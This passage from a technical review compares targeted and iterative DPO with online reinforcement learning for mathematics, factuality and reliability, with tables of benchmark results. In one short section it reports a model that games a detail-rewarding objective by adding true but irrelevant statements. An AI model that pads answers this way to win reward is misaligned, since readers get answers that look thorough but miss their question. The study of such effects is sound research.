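| General instruction model | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
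| Same model after mathematics SFT | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Specialised mathematics model | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Hard negatives beat random pairs by 1.6 to 3.0 points, several times the standard deviation between seeds. On MATH, random pairs made every model worse. Lu and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels, because an answer can be right by luck and a wrong answer can contain mostly sound reasoning.

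If they are correct, cleaner data may explain part of the advantage, since the verifier also favours chosen answers with coherent reasoning. The hard-negative runs also differed in their loss weights. To isolate the effect of near misses, a study would need to screen the chosen answers in both groups and give every pair the same weight. Lu and colleagues built the pairs only once, so their results support using hard negatives in one-shot DPO, not targeted rounds.

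### Online reinforcement learning

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their method, SAI-DPO, does not surpass online reinforcement learning. In their comparison, a model trained with PPO averaged 54.6, against 53.7 for SAI-DPO. The best version of SAI-DPO, which used topic labels from the 32-billion-parameter model, came within 0.2 points of PPO.

The PPO model was a public checkpoint from another group, so the comparison did not match the two methods' compute. Rao and colleagues list 400,000 training samples for PPO and 48,000 for SAI-DPO, but the SAI-DPO figure counts only the pairs left after filtering. If SAI-DPO selected 20,000 problems per round, as the untargeted version did, it generated about 1.3 million answers to them over eight rounds, plus 256,000 for the probes. The small number of pairs shortens the DPO updates but is a poor measure of the compute used to generate answers.

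Tu and colleagues trained their model, DPO-VP, with six rounds of DPO on 8,000 problems from MATH. They compared it with two models that other groups had trained by online reinforcement learning. All three started from the same model, used the same number of problems and were trained with a verifier. Tu and colleagues report hardware as well as accuracy.

| | DPO-VP | SimpleRL-Zero | PURE-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
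| MATH500 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |
| Minerva Math | 35.3 | 33.5 | 36.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| AMC23 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
| AIME24 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Average of all five | 48.2 | 48.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of the first three | 49.0 | 49.4 | 52.8 |
| Training hardware | 4 A800s, under 1 day | 32 H100s, 1.5 days | 8 A100s, 1 day |

All three scored well above the starting model's average of 32.0. DPO-VP's half-point lead over PURE-VR comes entirely from the two small contests, where it answered five more of the 70 questions correctly. It was 3.8 points behind on the three larger tests.

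The saving in hardware is clearer. DPO-VP needed just under 4 GPU-days, compared with 8 for PURE-VR and 48 for SimpleRL-Zero, which also used faster chips. It can also run on a single 80 GB GPU in about three days. However, these figures compare whole projects, and part of the difference may reflect how long each group chose to train.

DPO-VP came this close without choosing new problems according to the policy's failures, though Tu and colleagues did limit the training set to problems that MATH labels as moderately to very difficult. Another iterative DPO model was trained on more problems, 200,000, but did no better, averaging 47.0. Tu and colleagues still expect online reinforcement learning to have an advantage in long training runs, because DPO explores too little.

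### Hard prompts also help GRPO

Reinforcement learning can use targeted data too. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which tenth of a training set is most useful for GRPO. They sampled five answers to each GSM8K problem from the starting model, ranked the problems by pass rate and trained on about 750 of them. The table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

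| Model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best results every time. It beat training on the easiest problems by a wide margin on the first three models, but beat a random selection by only 1.0 to 4.7 points.

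This appears to be because harder problems gave GRPO more groups with both right and wrong answers, the only kind it learns from. With Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest problems had a mixed group, compared with 19% on random problems and 4% on the easiest. Across models and problem selections, the share of mixed groups explained about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy gains.

This advantage may not carry over fully to DPO. Iterative DPO with a verifier usually drops unmixed groups before training, so those groups waste samples but not updates. Harder prompts could still reduce the sampling DPO needs if they produce more mixed groups. Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty only once, before training, so their result supports selecting hard prompts, but they did not test reselecting them as the policy changes.

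Some of the large gains may come from GRPO teaching the models to present answers in the format that Pikus and colleagues' test required. In their tests, Qwen3-8B scored at most 86% on GSM8K after GRPO, but it scored 92.1% in Rao and colleagues' tests before any further training. There is also little evidence that the gains transfer to harder problems. Qwen3-4B solved five of 15 questions from AIME 2025 within eight attempts before training, and six after training on the hardest problems.

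Pikus and colleagues present hard examples as the best use of a limited annotation budget, but their method finds those examples by calculating pass rates, which requires the correct answer to every problem in the pool. The method saves training compute when answers already exist. Developers who have to pay for each answer would need another way to guess which problems are hard.

Hard prompts also help GRPO, so a fair test would give targeted data to both DPO and reinforcement learning. Rao and colleagues compared targeted DPO with ordinary PPO. PPO's lead would grow if targeting helped it too.

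### Learned reward models

All these comparisons with reinforcement learning use mathematics problems with verifiable answers. Rafailov and colleagues compared one-shot DPO with PPO under a learned reward model, but none of the studies discussed here makes that comparison for targeted rounds.

The results for mathematics may not apply to tasks scored by a learned reward model, because a low score from such a model does not always mean that the policy has failed. Targeting low scores could concentrate training on the reward model's errors. PPO can also exploit these errors, and it is unclear which method would suffer more.

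*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared targeted with random selection in online DPO, which generates new answers throughout training, using learned reward models. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The targeted version chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, measured by how improbable its own answers were on average. From these it took the answer pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

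Targeting brought no consistent gain in win rate against the SFT model, whether the judge was a learned reward model or a version of GPT-5. It also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. This is evidence against one kind of selection rather than against targeting errors in general, because a model can be uncertain about a sample without getting it wrong, and pairs with a large difference in implicit reward are often easy.

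The main benefit of targeted selection was stability in one weak model, Gemma-2B. When it trained for harmlessness with random selection, it lost an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points on general benchmarks, depending on the reward model. The losses varied greatly between seeds because some runs collapsed. With targeted selection, the average change was less than half a point. The difference between random and targeted selection was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Oh and colleagues also found that win rates could rise above 90% while general abilities deteriorated, so the collapse would not have been visible from win rates alone.

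### Is difficulty the right criterion?

A sample can be hard because the policy lacks a skill or because the sample's label is wrong. SamS, the method in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025), therefore selects samples on more than difficulty. It works on a fixed set of pairs and trains on half of each batch, which a small network chooses using the policy's internal state.

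The network learns to predict a score with three parts. The score is higher if the loss falls from one batch to the next, if the policy already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and if the policy gives the chosen answer a low probability. The second part favours easy pairs, to avoid ambiguous or mislabelled ones, while the third favours answers the policy has yet to learn.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The easiest pairs are those with the lowest validation loss, following Gao, Li and colleagues.

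| Pairs used for DPO | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All | 40.3% |
| Random half of each batch | 37.5% |
| Half of each batch, chosen by SamS | 42.2% |
| Easiest half of the dataset | 41.7% |
| Easiest half, then 75% of each batch chosen by SamS | 46.5% |

Training on the easiest half beat training on everything, and combining it with SamS worked best. In mathematics, by contrast, the easiest pairs were by far the worst choice. Label reliability could explain the difference. In another test, Huang, Ban and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels in a dialogue dataset. Plain DPO's test accuracy fell from about 64% to 58%, while SamS's fell from 67% to 64%. Verified mathematics answers produce fewer mislabelled pairs, so a hard pair is more likely to reflect a real gap in the policy's skills. But the two settings also differ in task and in how the answers were produced, and neither study varied label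 quality and difficulty together.

SamS took 2.4 hours, against 2.3 for plain DPO, whereas finding the easiest half took several extra hours of training. However, the SamS experiment did not test repeated rounds, because the answers never changed.

DOTA, introduced in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, selects preference pairs by the estimated size of the update they would cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue against selecting pairs by reward gap, because a pair with a clear difference in quality teaches the policy little if the policy already prefers the better answer. They estimate the gradient from the relative probability of the two answers under the current policy. A large estimated gradient suggests that the policy has not yet learned the preference, so DOTA is a way of targeting hard pairs.

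DOTA also chooses questions before generating most of the answers, so it reduces sampling as well as training. On chat and dialogue data, it cut total compute to about a third for three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and results on 13 tasks were comparable to training on all the data. SAI-DPO's filter similarly dropped 28% of the pairs with almost no change in accuracy. Both results are better evidence that targeting saves compute than that it produces a stronger model.

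## Does it make models more factual and more reliable?

DPO can make a model more factual if developers label the preference pairs for factual accuracy, but ordinary preference pairs often make it less factual. Three studies report gains from repeated rounds, but none isolates the effect of repetition or chooses prompts that the current policy fails on. The main evidence on reliability comes from one-shot DPO, which made models more consistent on problems they could already solve, though extra SFT did about as well.

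A model can reason better and still state more falsehoods, so the mathematics gains in the previous section do not show that models became more factual or more reliable. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, split long answers into claims and checked each one with a web search. Of the claims made by QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, 38.3% were correct, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, its counterpart without that training.

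### How preference pairs can reward confident errors

DPO trains a model to favour whichever answer the dataset lists as chosen, whether or not it is true, and annotators sometimes choose a fluent, confident answer over a correct one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a question about the capital of Australia. If annotators prefer a polished sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra", DPO makes the false answer more probable relative to the true one.

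Their method, F-DPO, corrects such pairs. Chaduvula and colleagues started from a public preference dataset and used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual or hallucinated. They also had a language model insert errors into correct answers, which gave them more pairs with a clear factual difference. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It also adds a margin to the loss:

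$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(u - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)$$

As before, $u$ is the gap in implicit reward. After the swaps, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 if both answers have the same label. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with a factual difference would start with a gradient weight of almost 1, compared with 0.5 in plain DPO, and the weight would stay above 0.5 until $u$ reached 10. In plain DPO, the weight falls to about 0.12 by the time $u$ reaches 2.

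The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, on held-out prompts from the same dataset and on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Held-out: before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
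| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

On the held-out prompts, standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models. With F-DPO, all seven hallucinated less than with standard DPO, and all except Gemma-2-2B hallucinated less than before training. The benefit mostly disappeared on AlpacaEval, where F-DPO reduced the rate for four models and raised it for three, including Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the held-out prompts. Rates on AlpacaEval were already low before training, so there was less room for improvement.

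GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned its preferences. Its scores also mix factuality with safety. In one published example, it gave an answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer encouraged illegal acts, and gave a refusal 9. However, Chaduvula and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human ratings on a sample of answers. The multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, do not depend on the judge. On 500 of them, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

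Five of the models were also trained with each part of F-DPO alone. Their average hallucination rate on the held-out prompts was 20.0% with standard DPO, 16.3% with swapped labels, 13.1% with the margin and 7.9% with both. The margin seems to reduce hallucinations more than swapping labels does, but the two effects may overlap. If the formula applies unchanged to a pair whose chosen answer is the hallucinated one, $\Delta h$ is −1 and the gradient weight falls almost to zero. The margin would then remove most of the misleading pairs' influence even without a swap.

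F-DPO runs only once and weights each pair by how much its two responses differ in factuality, regardless of difficulty. Its gains therefore come from the labels and the loss, not from repeated rounds or a focus on hard samples.

### What repeated rounds add

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, ran three rounds of training on Gemma-2B. Each round used about 1,100 new questions, 30 on each of 38 topics, and new answers from the latest policy. GPT-3.5 split the answers into single statements and checked them against Wikipedia. They trained the model with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and applied a version of its loss to individual sentences. The questions did not depend on the policy's errors, so the rounds were untargeted.

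Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, aimed to make image descriptions faithful to the picture. Their method, APASI, uses the policy's own description as the chosen answer. To make the rejected answer, it replaces some sentences with descriptions of objects that are probably not in the picture but often appear alongside those that are. For example, it might add a dining table to the description of a photograph of a couch. The policy writes these sentences without seeing the image, because models tend to invent objects when they rely on language alone. APASI needs no outside judge, but it does not remove errors already present in the chosen description.

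The table compares one round of tuning with three. FactAlign's F1 score rises with both the share of statements that are correct and the number of correct statements, up to 100 per answer.

| Measure | Before | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactAlign: F1 score | 61.7 | 77.1 | 86.5 |
| FactAlign: correct share of statements | 77.4% | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| APASI: descriptions with an invented object | 51.0% | 38.1% | 31.7% |
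| APASI: invented share of objects, first benchmark | 13.7% | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| APASI: invented share of objects, second benchmark | 7.8% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

FactAlign's large gain in F1 comes mostly from longer answers. The average number of statements per answer rose from 67 to 135, while the share of correct ones rose by only 2.2 points. The average answer therefore went from about 15 wrong statements to about 28. The longer answers give readers more information, but anyone who needs to trust each answer has more errors to find.

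The three-round run also used three times as many factual questions as the one-round run. Huang and Chen found that training for more epochs on the same data made the model worse, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement. They did not run a single round on all the questions, which would have shown how much the newer answers contributed.

APASI's three rounds reused the same 23,000 images with new descriptions. A single round on 130,000 images did better on all three measures in the table, and 23.2% of its descriptions contained an invented object. That run had about twice as many pairs in total, so the comparison does not show that repetition is useless, but it suggests that developers with plenty of unlabelled images should try using more of them before adding rounds.

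*REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training models to answer questions from a supplied document. The method runs five main rounds, each with 1,000 questions and documents. Each round starts by pairing an answer the policy gave when it had the document with one it gave when it did not. In up to two further steps, the method pairs the current policy's answer with the previous version's. A separate model scores how well the document supports each answer, and the method keeps a pair only if the chosen answer scores higher by a set amount.

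NQ-Swap tests whether a model follows a document that contradicts what it has memorised. REFO raised Llama-3-8B's score from 73.5% to 90.1%, compared with 82.8% for Context-DPO, an earlier method that uses a fixed dataset. Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.4% before training, 82.1% with Context-DPO and 84.8% with REFO. On ConFiQA-MC, a harder test with several conflicts per question, REFO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 40.2% to 43.2%, below Context-DPO's 47.0%. The methods use different data, and Wang and colleagues start from a model with some earlier fine-tuning for faithfulness, so these figures do not show how much the repeated rounds of training contributed.

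Greater faithfulness to a document can also make a model less factual. Wang and colleagues give the example of a document that lists 775 episodes for a single season of a television drama. A perfectly faithful model would repeat that number. Faithfulness therefore improves factual accuracy only when the document is more reliable than the model's memory.

### Easy pairs or hard pairs?

REFO prioritises easy pairs over hard ones. In each round, it trains first on the pairs with the largest difference in score, and Wang and colleagues report that this makes training smoother. It also raises the minimum difference required over the rounds, from 0.2 to 0.4 for the initial pairs, so later rounds exclude more pairs with close scores.

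REFO discards a pair if the current policy's answer is less faithful than its predecessor's. The second stage therefore reinforces existing improvements and ignores new errors, which a targeted round would select. REFO could train on these pairs by using the previous version's better answer as the chosen one.

APASI instead makes its pairs harder each round. It replaces 60% of the sentences in the first round, 40% in the second and 20% in the third, so the two descriptions become more alike. Lu, Zhang and colleagues compared this schedule with the reverse order and with fixed shares of 20% and 60%. In a single round, the harder pairs (20%) worked better than the easier ones. Over three rounds, moving from easy to hard gave the smoothest progress and the best final result, 3.6% above its first round.

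This is evidence for increasing the difficulty of pairs gradually, but not for choosing them by the policy's errors, because the schedule is the same for every image. The comparison used MMVet, a test of general ability with images, so it does not show which schedule reduces hallucinations most.

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, keep a fixed dataset and change the weight of each pair, again for models that answer questions about images. They estimate difficulty from the gap between the two answers, measured with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and with the probabilities that another image model gives each answer. Each pair then gets a multiplier $\hat\beta$, from 1 for the hardest to 2 for the easiest:

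$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\hat\beta\,u), \qquad \text{gradient weight} = \hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta\,u)$$

This formula gives easy pairs more weight at first. When $u$ is zero, the easiest pairs have a weight of 1.0 and the hardest 0.5. The order reverses once $u$ passes about 0.9, and at $u = 2$ an easy pair has a weight of 0.04 and a hard pair 0.12. DA-DPO thus learns easy pairs quickly, then reduces their weight sooner than plain DPO does.

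Across three random seeds, Qiu and colleagues found a smaller gap in implicit reward between easy and hard held-out pairs with DA-DPO than with plain DPO. The gap can shrink because the model learns less from easy pairs, even if it learns no more from hard ones, and they did find that the rewards of easy pairs grew more slowly. They also report fewer hallucinations and better general performance than with plain DPO. Part of the improvement may come from a stronger overall constraint, because the average multiplier on $\beta$ is about 1.5. This is like raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.3 for every pair, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

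### Online reinforcement learning and the cost of precision

A model can avoid false statements by saying less. An answer with one true claim has perfect precision (the share of claims that are correct), while an answer with 50 claims probably contains some mistakes. The more precise answer in a preference pair is therefore often the shorter one, and DPO can train the model to write short answers instead of accurate ones.

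Chen and colleagues guarded against this when they compared one-shot DPO with GRPO. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering. For DPO, they sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 questions and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided the answers' lengths differed by no more than about 10%. GRPO used the same questions with this reward:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

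$F$ is the number of correct claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The last term adds $\mu$ if a language model prefers the new answer to the original model's. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the original model.

| Training | Correct share of claims | Correct claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
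| SFT, then one-shot DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

With the limit on length, DPO did not shorten answers in the way Chen and colleagues feared. The DPO model made more correct claims than the original model and almost matched the main GRPO model (last row) on precision. But GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the GRPO model's answers.

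Most of the 16.6-point gap in win rate between GRPO and DPO comes from what the training rewarded. The DPO pairs were chosen without regard to relevance, and when GRPO's reward also left it out, GRPO's win rate was 43.5%, which is 5.7 points above DPO's. DPO might close some of the remaining gap if developers ranked its answers by the same combined reward or sampled new answers in rounds, but Chen and colleagues tested neither.

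Rewarding detail but not relevance produced the most precise and detailed answers, but also the lowest win rate. The model had learned to add true statements that did not answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he practised immigration law and then listed correct facts about immigration law in general. Targeted rounds that rank answers by precision alone could have the same problem.

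GRPO used fewer answers than DPO. It generated about 16,000, with four per question and one pass through the data, while building the DPO pairs took about 40,000. But GRPO used more hardware at once, with 40 H100 chips for training and generation and another 32 for checking claims, compared with 16 for the DPO run.

None of these studies compares one-shot DPO, untargeted rounds of DPO, targeted rounds and reinforcement learning on factuality with equal data. Chen and colleagues come closest, since their DPO and GRPO runs share a starting model and a set of questions, but they did not run DPO iteratively. Their DPO pairs also have the widest available gap in precision, which makes them easy by the reward-gap measure. A targeted version would need a checker that works on difficult questions, where wrong labels may be more common.

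### Why average accuracy hides unreliability

A model with high average accuracy can still be unreliable. If its pass rate on a question is $p$ and its attempts are independent, the probability that all $k$ attempts are correct is $p^k$. With a pass rate of 0.8, the probability of four correct answers in four attempts is $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. The probability of at least one correct answer is 0.998, so the same model would score almost perfectly on a test that counts only the best attempt.

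Small gains in pass rate can greatly improve reliability. Raising the pass rate from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 15 points to average accuracy, but it adds 40 points to the chance that all four answers are correct, which rises from 0.41 to 0.81.

Across a whole test, the result also depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose one model has a pass rate of 0.8 on every question, and another always answers 80% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 80%, but their all-four-correct rates are 41% and 80%. Developers therefore cannot calculate reliability from average accuracy. They have to sample each question several times. If $c$ of $n$ samples are right, an unbiased estimate of the all-$k$-correct probability is

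$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With six right answers in eight samples and $k = 4$, the estimate is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the observed pass rate of 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32, and this method overestimates on average.

This measure suits iterative DPO because right–wrong pairs from the policy's own samples come only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Training on these pairs should make the policy answer such questions correctly more often, with less effect on questions it never answers correctly. The factuality results above do not test this, since they concern the quality of individual answers, not whether a model is right on every attempt.

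### More consistent answers to solvable problems

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models to translate a question into formal logic, check the logic with a program called Z3, and revise their work before answering. The training examples came from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash. The researchers first used SFT to train the Qwen models to imitate its well-supported correct solutions, then used one run of DPO to train them to prefer these to failed or poorly supported ones. To measure reliability, they tested each model four times on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks.

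| Model | All four right: before | SFT | SFT and DPO | At least one right: before | SFT | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 9 billion | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 27 billion | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

For the two smaller models, SFT accounts for most of the improvement. DPO raised the share of problems with all four answers correct by between 1.1 and 2.5 points, mainly by making the models more consistent on problems they could already sometimes solve. With the smallest model, about 180 more problems had four correct answers after DPO than after SFT. Only 25 problems went from no correct answers after SFT to at least one after DPO, and eight went the other way. The benefit is uneven across benchmarks. When each benchmark counts equally, DPO's gain over SFT for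 the smallest model falls from 2.5 points to 0.8.

Before training, the smallest model solved 2,379 problems in one, two or three of its four attempts. After SFT and DPO, it solved 86.7% of these in all four attempts. Some of that change would have appeared without training, because the model had missed a perfect score on some of these problems only by chance. The rates at which it solved problems in all four attempts across the full set avoid this bias, because they include every problem.

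Ganguly and colleagues also changed the training of the smallest model and tested it on 1,000 problems from five difficult benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy | At least one right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT with the same compute | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| SFT, then DPO with three levels of quality | 58.6% | 69.9% | 41.9% |
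| SFT without checks on the quality of the logic | 58.3% | 71.2% | 40.3% |
| SFT on final answers only | 40.7% | 65.4% | 12.6% |

Further SFT made the model as reliable as DPO did, so learning from rejected answers was not necessary for this gain. The model gave at least one right answer on slightly more problems after DPO (71.8%) than after further SFT (70.0%). The content of the examples mattered far more than the choice between the two methods, since training on final answers without the steps that led to them cut the share of problems with all four answers correct to 12.6%.

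The DPO pairs contain DeepSeek's mistakes, which may differ from those of the models being trained. Targeted rounds would use the trained model's own mistakes, but Ganguly and colleagues did not test such rounds. After SFT, only about 10% of the test problems were in the solvable range for the smallest model, and about 3% for the largest, so pairs containing the model's own mistakes may be scarce.

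## When do hard samples make the model worse?

Hard samples are most likely to harm a model when their labels are unreliable or when the model cannot yet produce a good answer. Chat data often has both problems, and several studies found that models learned more from it without the hardest pairs or prompts. Most of the gains from hard samples come from mathematics, where a verifier can remove many of the harmful samples.

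"Worse" can mean that hard samples improve a model less than easy ones do, or that adding them to the rest of the data lowers the final score. In most of the experiments below, the model was still better after training on hard samples than before.

### Pairs that models are slow to learn

The main evidence against hard preference pairs comes from Gao and colleagues, who rank pairs by validation loss. They used UltraFeedback and Argilla's smaller chat dataset to train four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They trained each model in three ways, using all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, or only the easiest pairs (half of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla). On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered win rates by 9.4% across the four models. The order of the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

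Those win rates came from a reward model, whose scores may not match people's preferences. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, still beat plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with length-controlled win rates of 27.1% against 15.1% for Mistral-7B and 24.9% against 18.2% for Llama-3-8B. However, they took the plain DPO scores from another group's paper and chose the 50% cut-off using the benchmark's own 805 prompts.

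A later comparison by Pang and colleagues, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, was less favourable to Selective DPO. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Selective DPO had a much higher raw win rate than plain DPO on Llama-3-8B (30.4% against 16.8%), but a slightly lower one after correction for length (8.9% against 9.4%). Its length-controlled rate was also lower on Mistral-7B (3.9% against 5.1%). Much of the gain in raw win rate may therefore come from longer answers, a tendency that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

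Gao and colleagues also tried to find out why the hard pairs did harm. They reversed labels, changed the learning rate, and mixed random pairs into every batch, which should have stopped the model from forgetting the easy ones. None of this helped. They conclude that the pairs were too hard for the model rather than mislabelled.

They ran these tests on the Argilla data, the cleaner of the two datasets. The drop was larger on UltraFeedback, which they say contains mislabelled pairs, so wrong labels could explain part of that drop. When they corrected the UltraFeedback labels that a reward model flagged as wrong, plain DPO's length-controlled win rate rose by only 0.3 points on Mistral-7B and 0.9 on Llama-3-8B. This correction would miss any error that the reward model shares with the original labels.

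Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. Gao and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on different shares of the Argilla data, always starting with the easiest pairs. The curve they fitted to the win rates peaked at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

### Prompts that receive low rewards

Xiao and colleagues tested hard prompts instead of hard pairs. They sampled five answers from the policy for each UltraFeedback prompt, paired the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest, and ran one round of DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column averages three random selections from the other three-quarters of the prompts.

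| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Same number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts improved all three models, but helped Tulu and Mistral less than easier prompts did. Adding the hardest quarter to the rest of the data slightly lowered these two models' scores.

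On AlpacaEval 2, Tulu did best when trained on only the easiest 30% of prompts, with a win rate of 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for all the prompts and 33.5% for a random 30%. Xiao and colleagues chose this share by testing several on the same benchmark, so the result may be slightly inflated. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the easiest 30% beat the full set by less, 40.1% to 38.8%.

A model's tolerance for hard prompts depends on more than its size. The Llama and Tulu models both build on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so the difference in how they handled hard prompts must come from their earlier fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues suggest instead that Llama coped because it has greater capacity.

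Other remedies did not work. Training Tulu on prompts ordered from easy to hard gave a win rate of 33.8%, slightly below the 34.4% for random order. Xiao and colleagues then tried to improve the chosen answers for the hardest prompts, either by taking the best of 20 samples or by using answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the two settings they tested, the best-of-20 answers gave win rates of 33.6% and 33.2%, and the Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers gave 34.4% and 26.1%.

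They take this as evidence that low-quality chosen answers are not the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because even 20 samples may contain no good answer to a very hard prompt, and answers from another model differ in style as well as quality.

### Giving wrongly ranked pairs less weight

FocalPO keeps every pair but changes the loss. Write $s = \sigma(u)$ for the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the labelled preference. Plain DPO minimises $-\log s$, while FocalPO minimises $-s^{\gamma}\log s$, which gives each pair the gradient weight

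$$s^{\gamma}\,(1-s)\,(1+\gamma\log s)$$

Liu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05. They also tested a version that emphasises wrongly ranked pairs, with the loss $-(1-s)\log s$. The weights work out as follows:

| Loss | Ranked wrongly ($u=-2$) | Undecided ($u=0$) | Ranked correctly ($u=+2$) | Ratio of wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 7 |
| FocalPO | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 6 |
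| Version that emphasises errors | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 36 |

FocalPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral-7B. The version that emphasises errors did worse than plain DPO.

Liu and colleagues' results support limiting the influence of wrongly ranked pairs, but not ignoring them. They conclude that training should focus on pairs the model already ranks correctly, yet FocalPO still gives wrongly ranked pairs several times the weight of correctly ranked ones. They also say its weight peaks near zero, when it peaks at about $u = -2.2$. Their comparison is uneven because one version slightly reduces DPO's emphasis on errors and the other multiplies it by five.

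### When there is no good answer to learn from

A reward model can always rank one answer best and another worst, even if all of them are bad. If a policy gives a good answer to a prompt 1% of the time, five samples will contain no good answer in 95% of cases. The best and worst of the five still form a pair, so DPO trains the policy to prefer one bad answer to another. In mathematics, a verifier would reject all five answers and the prompt would drop out of the round.

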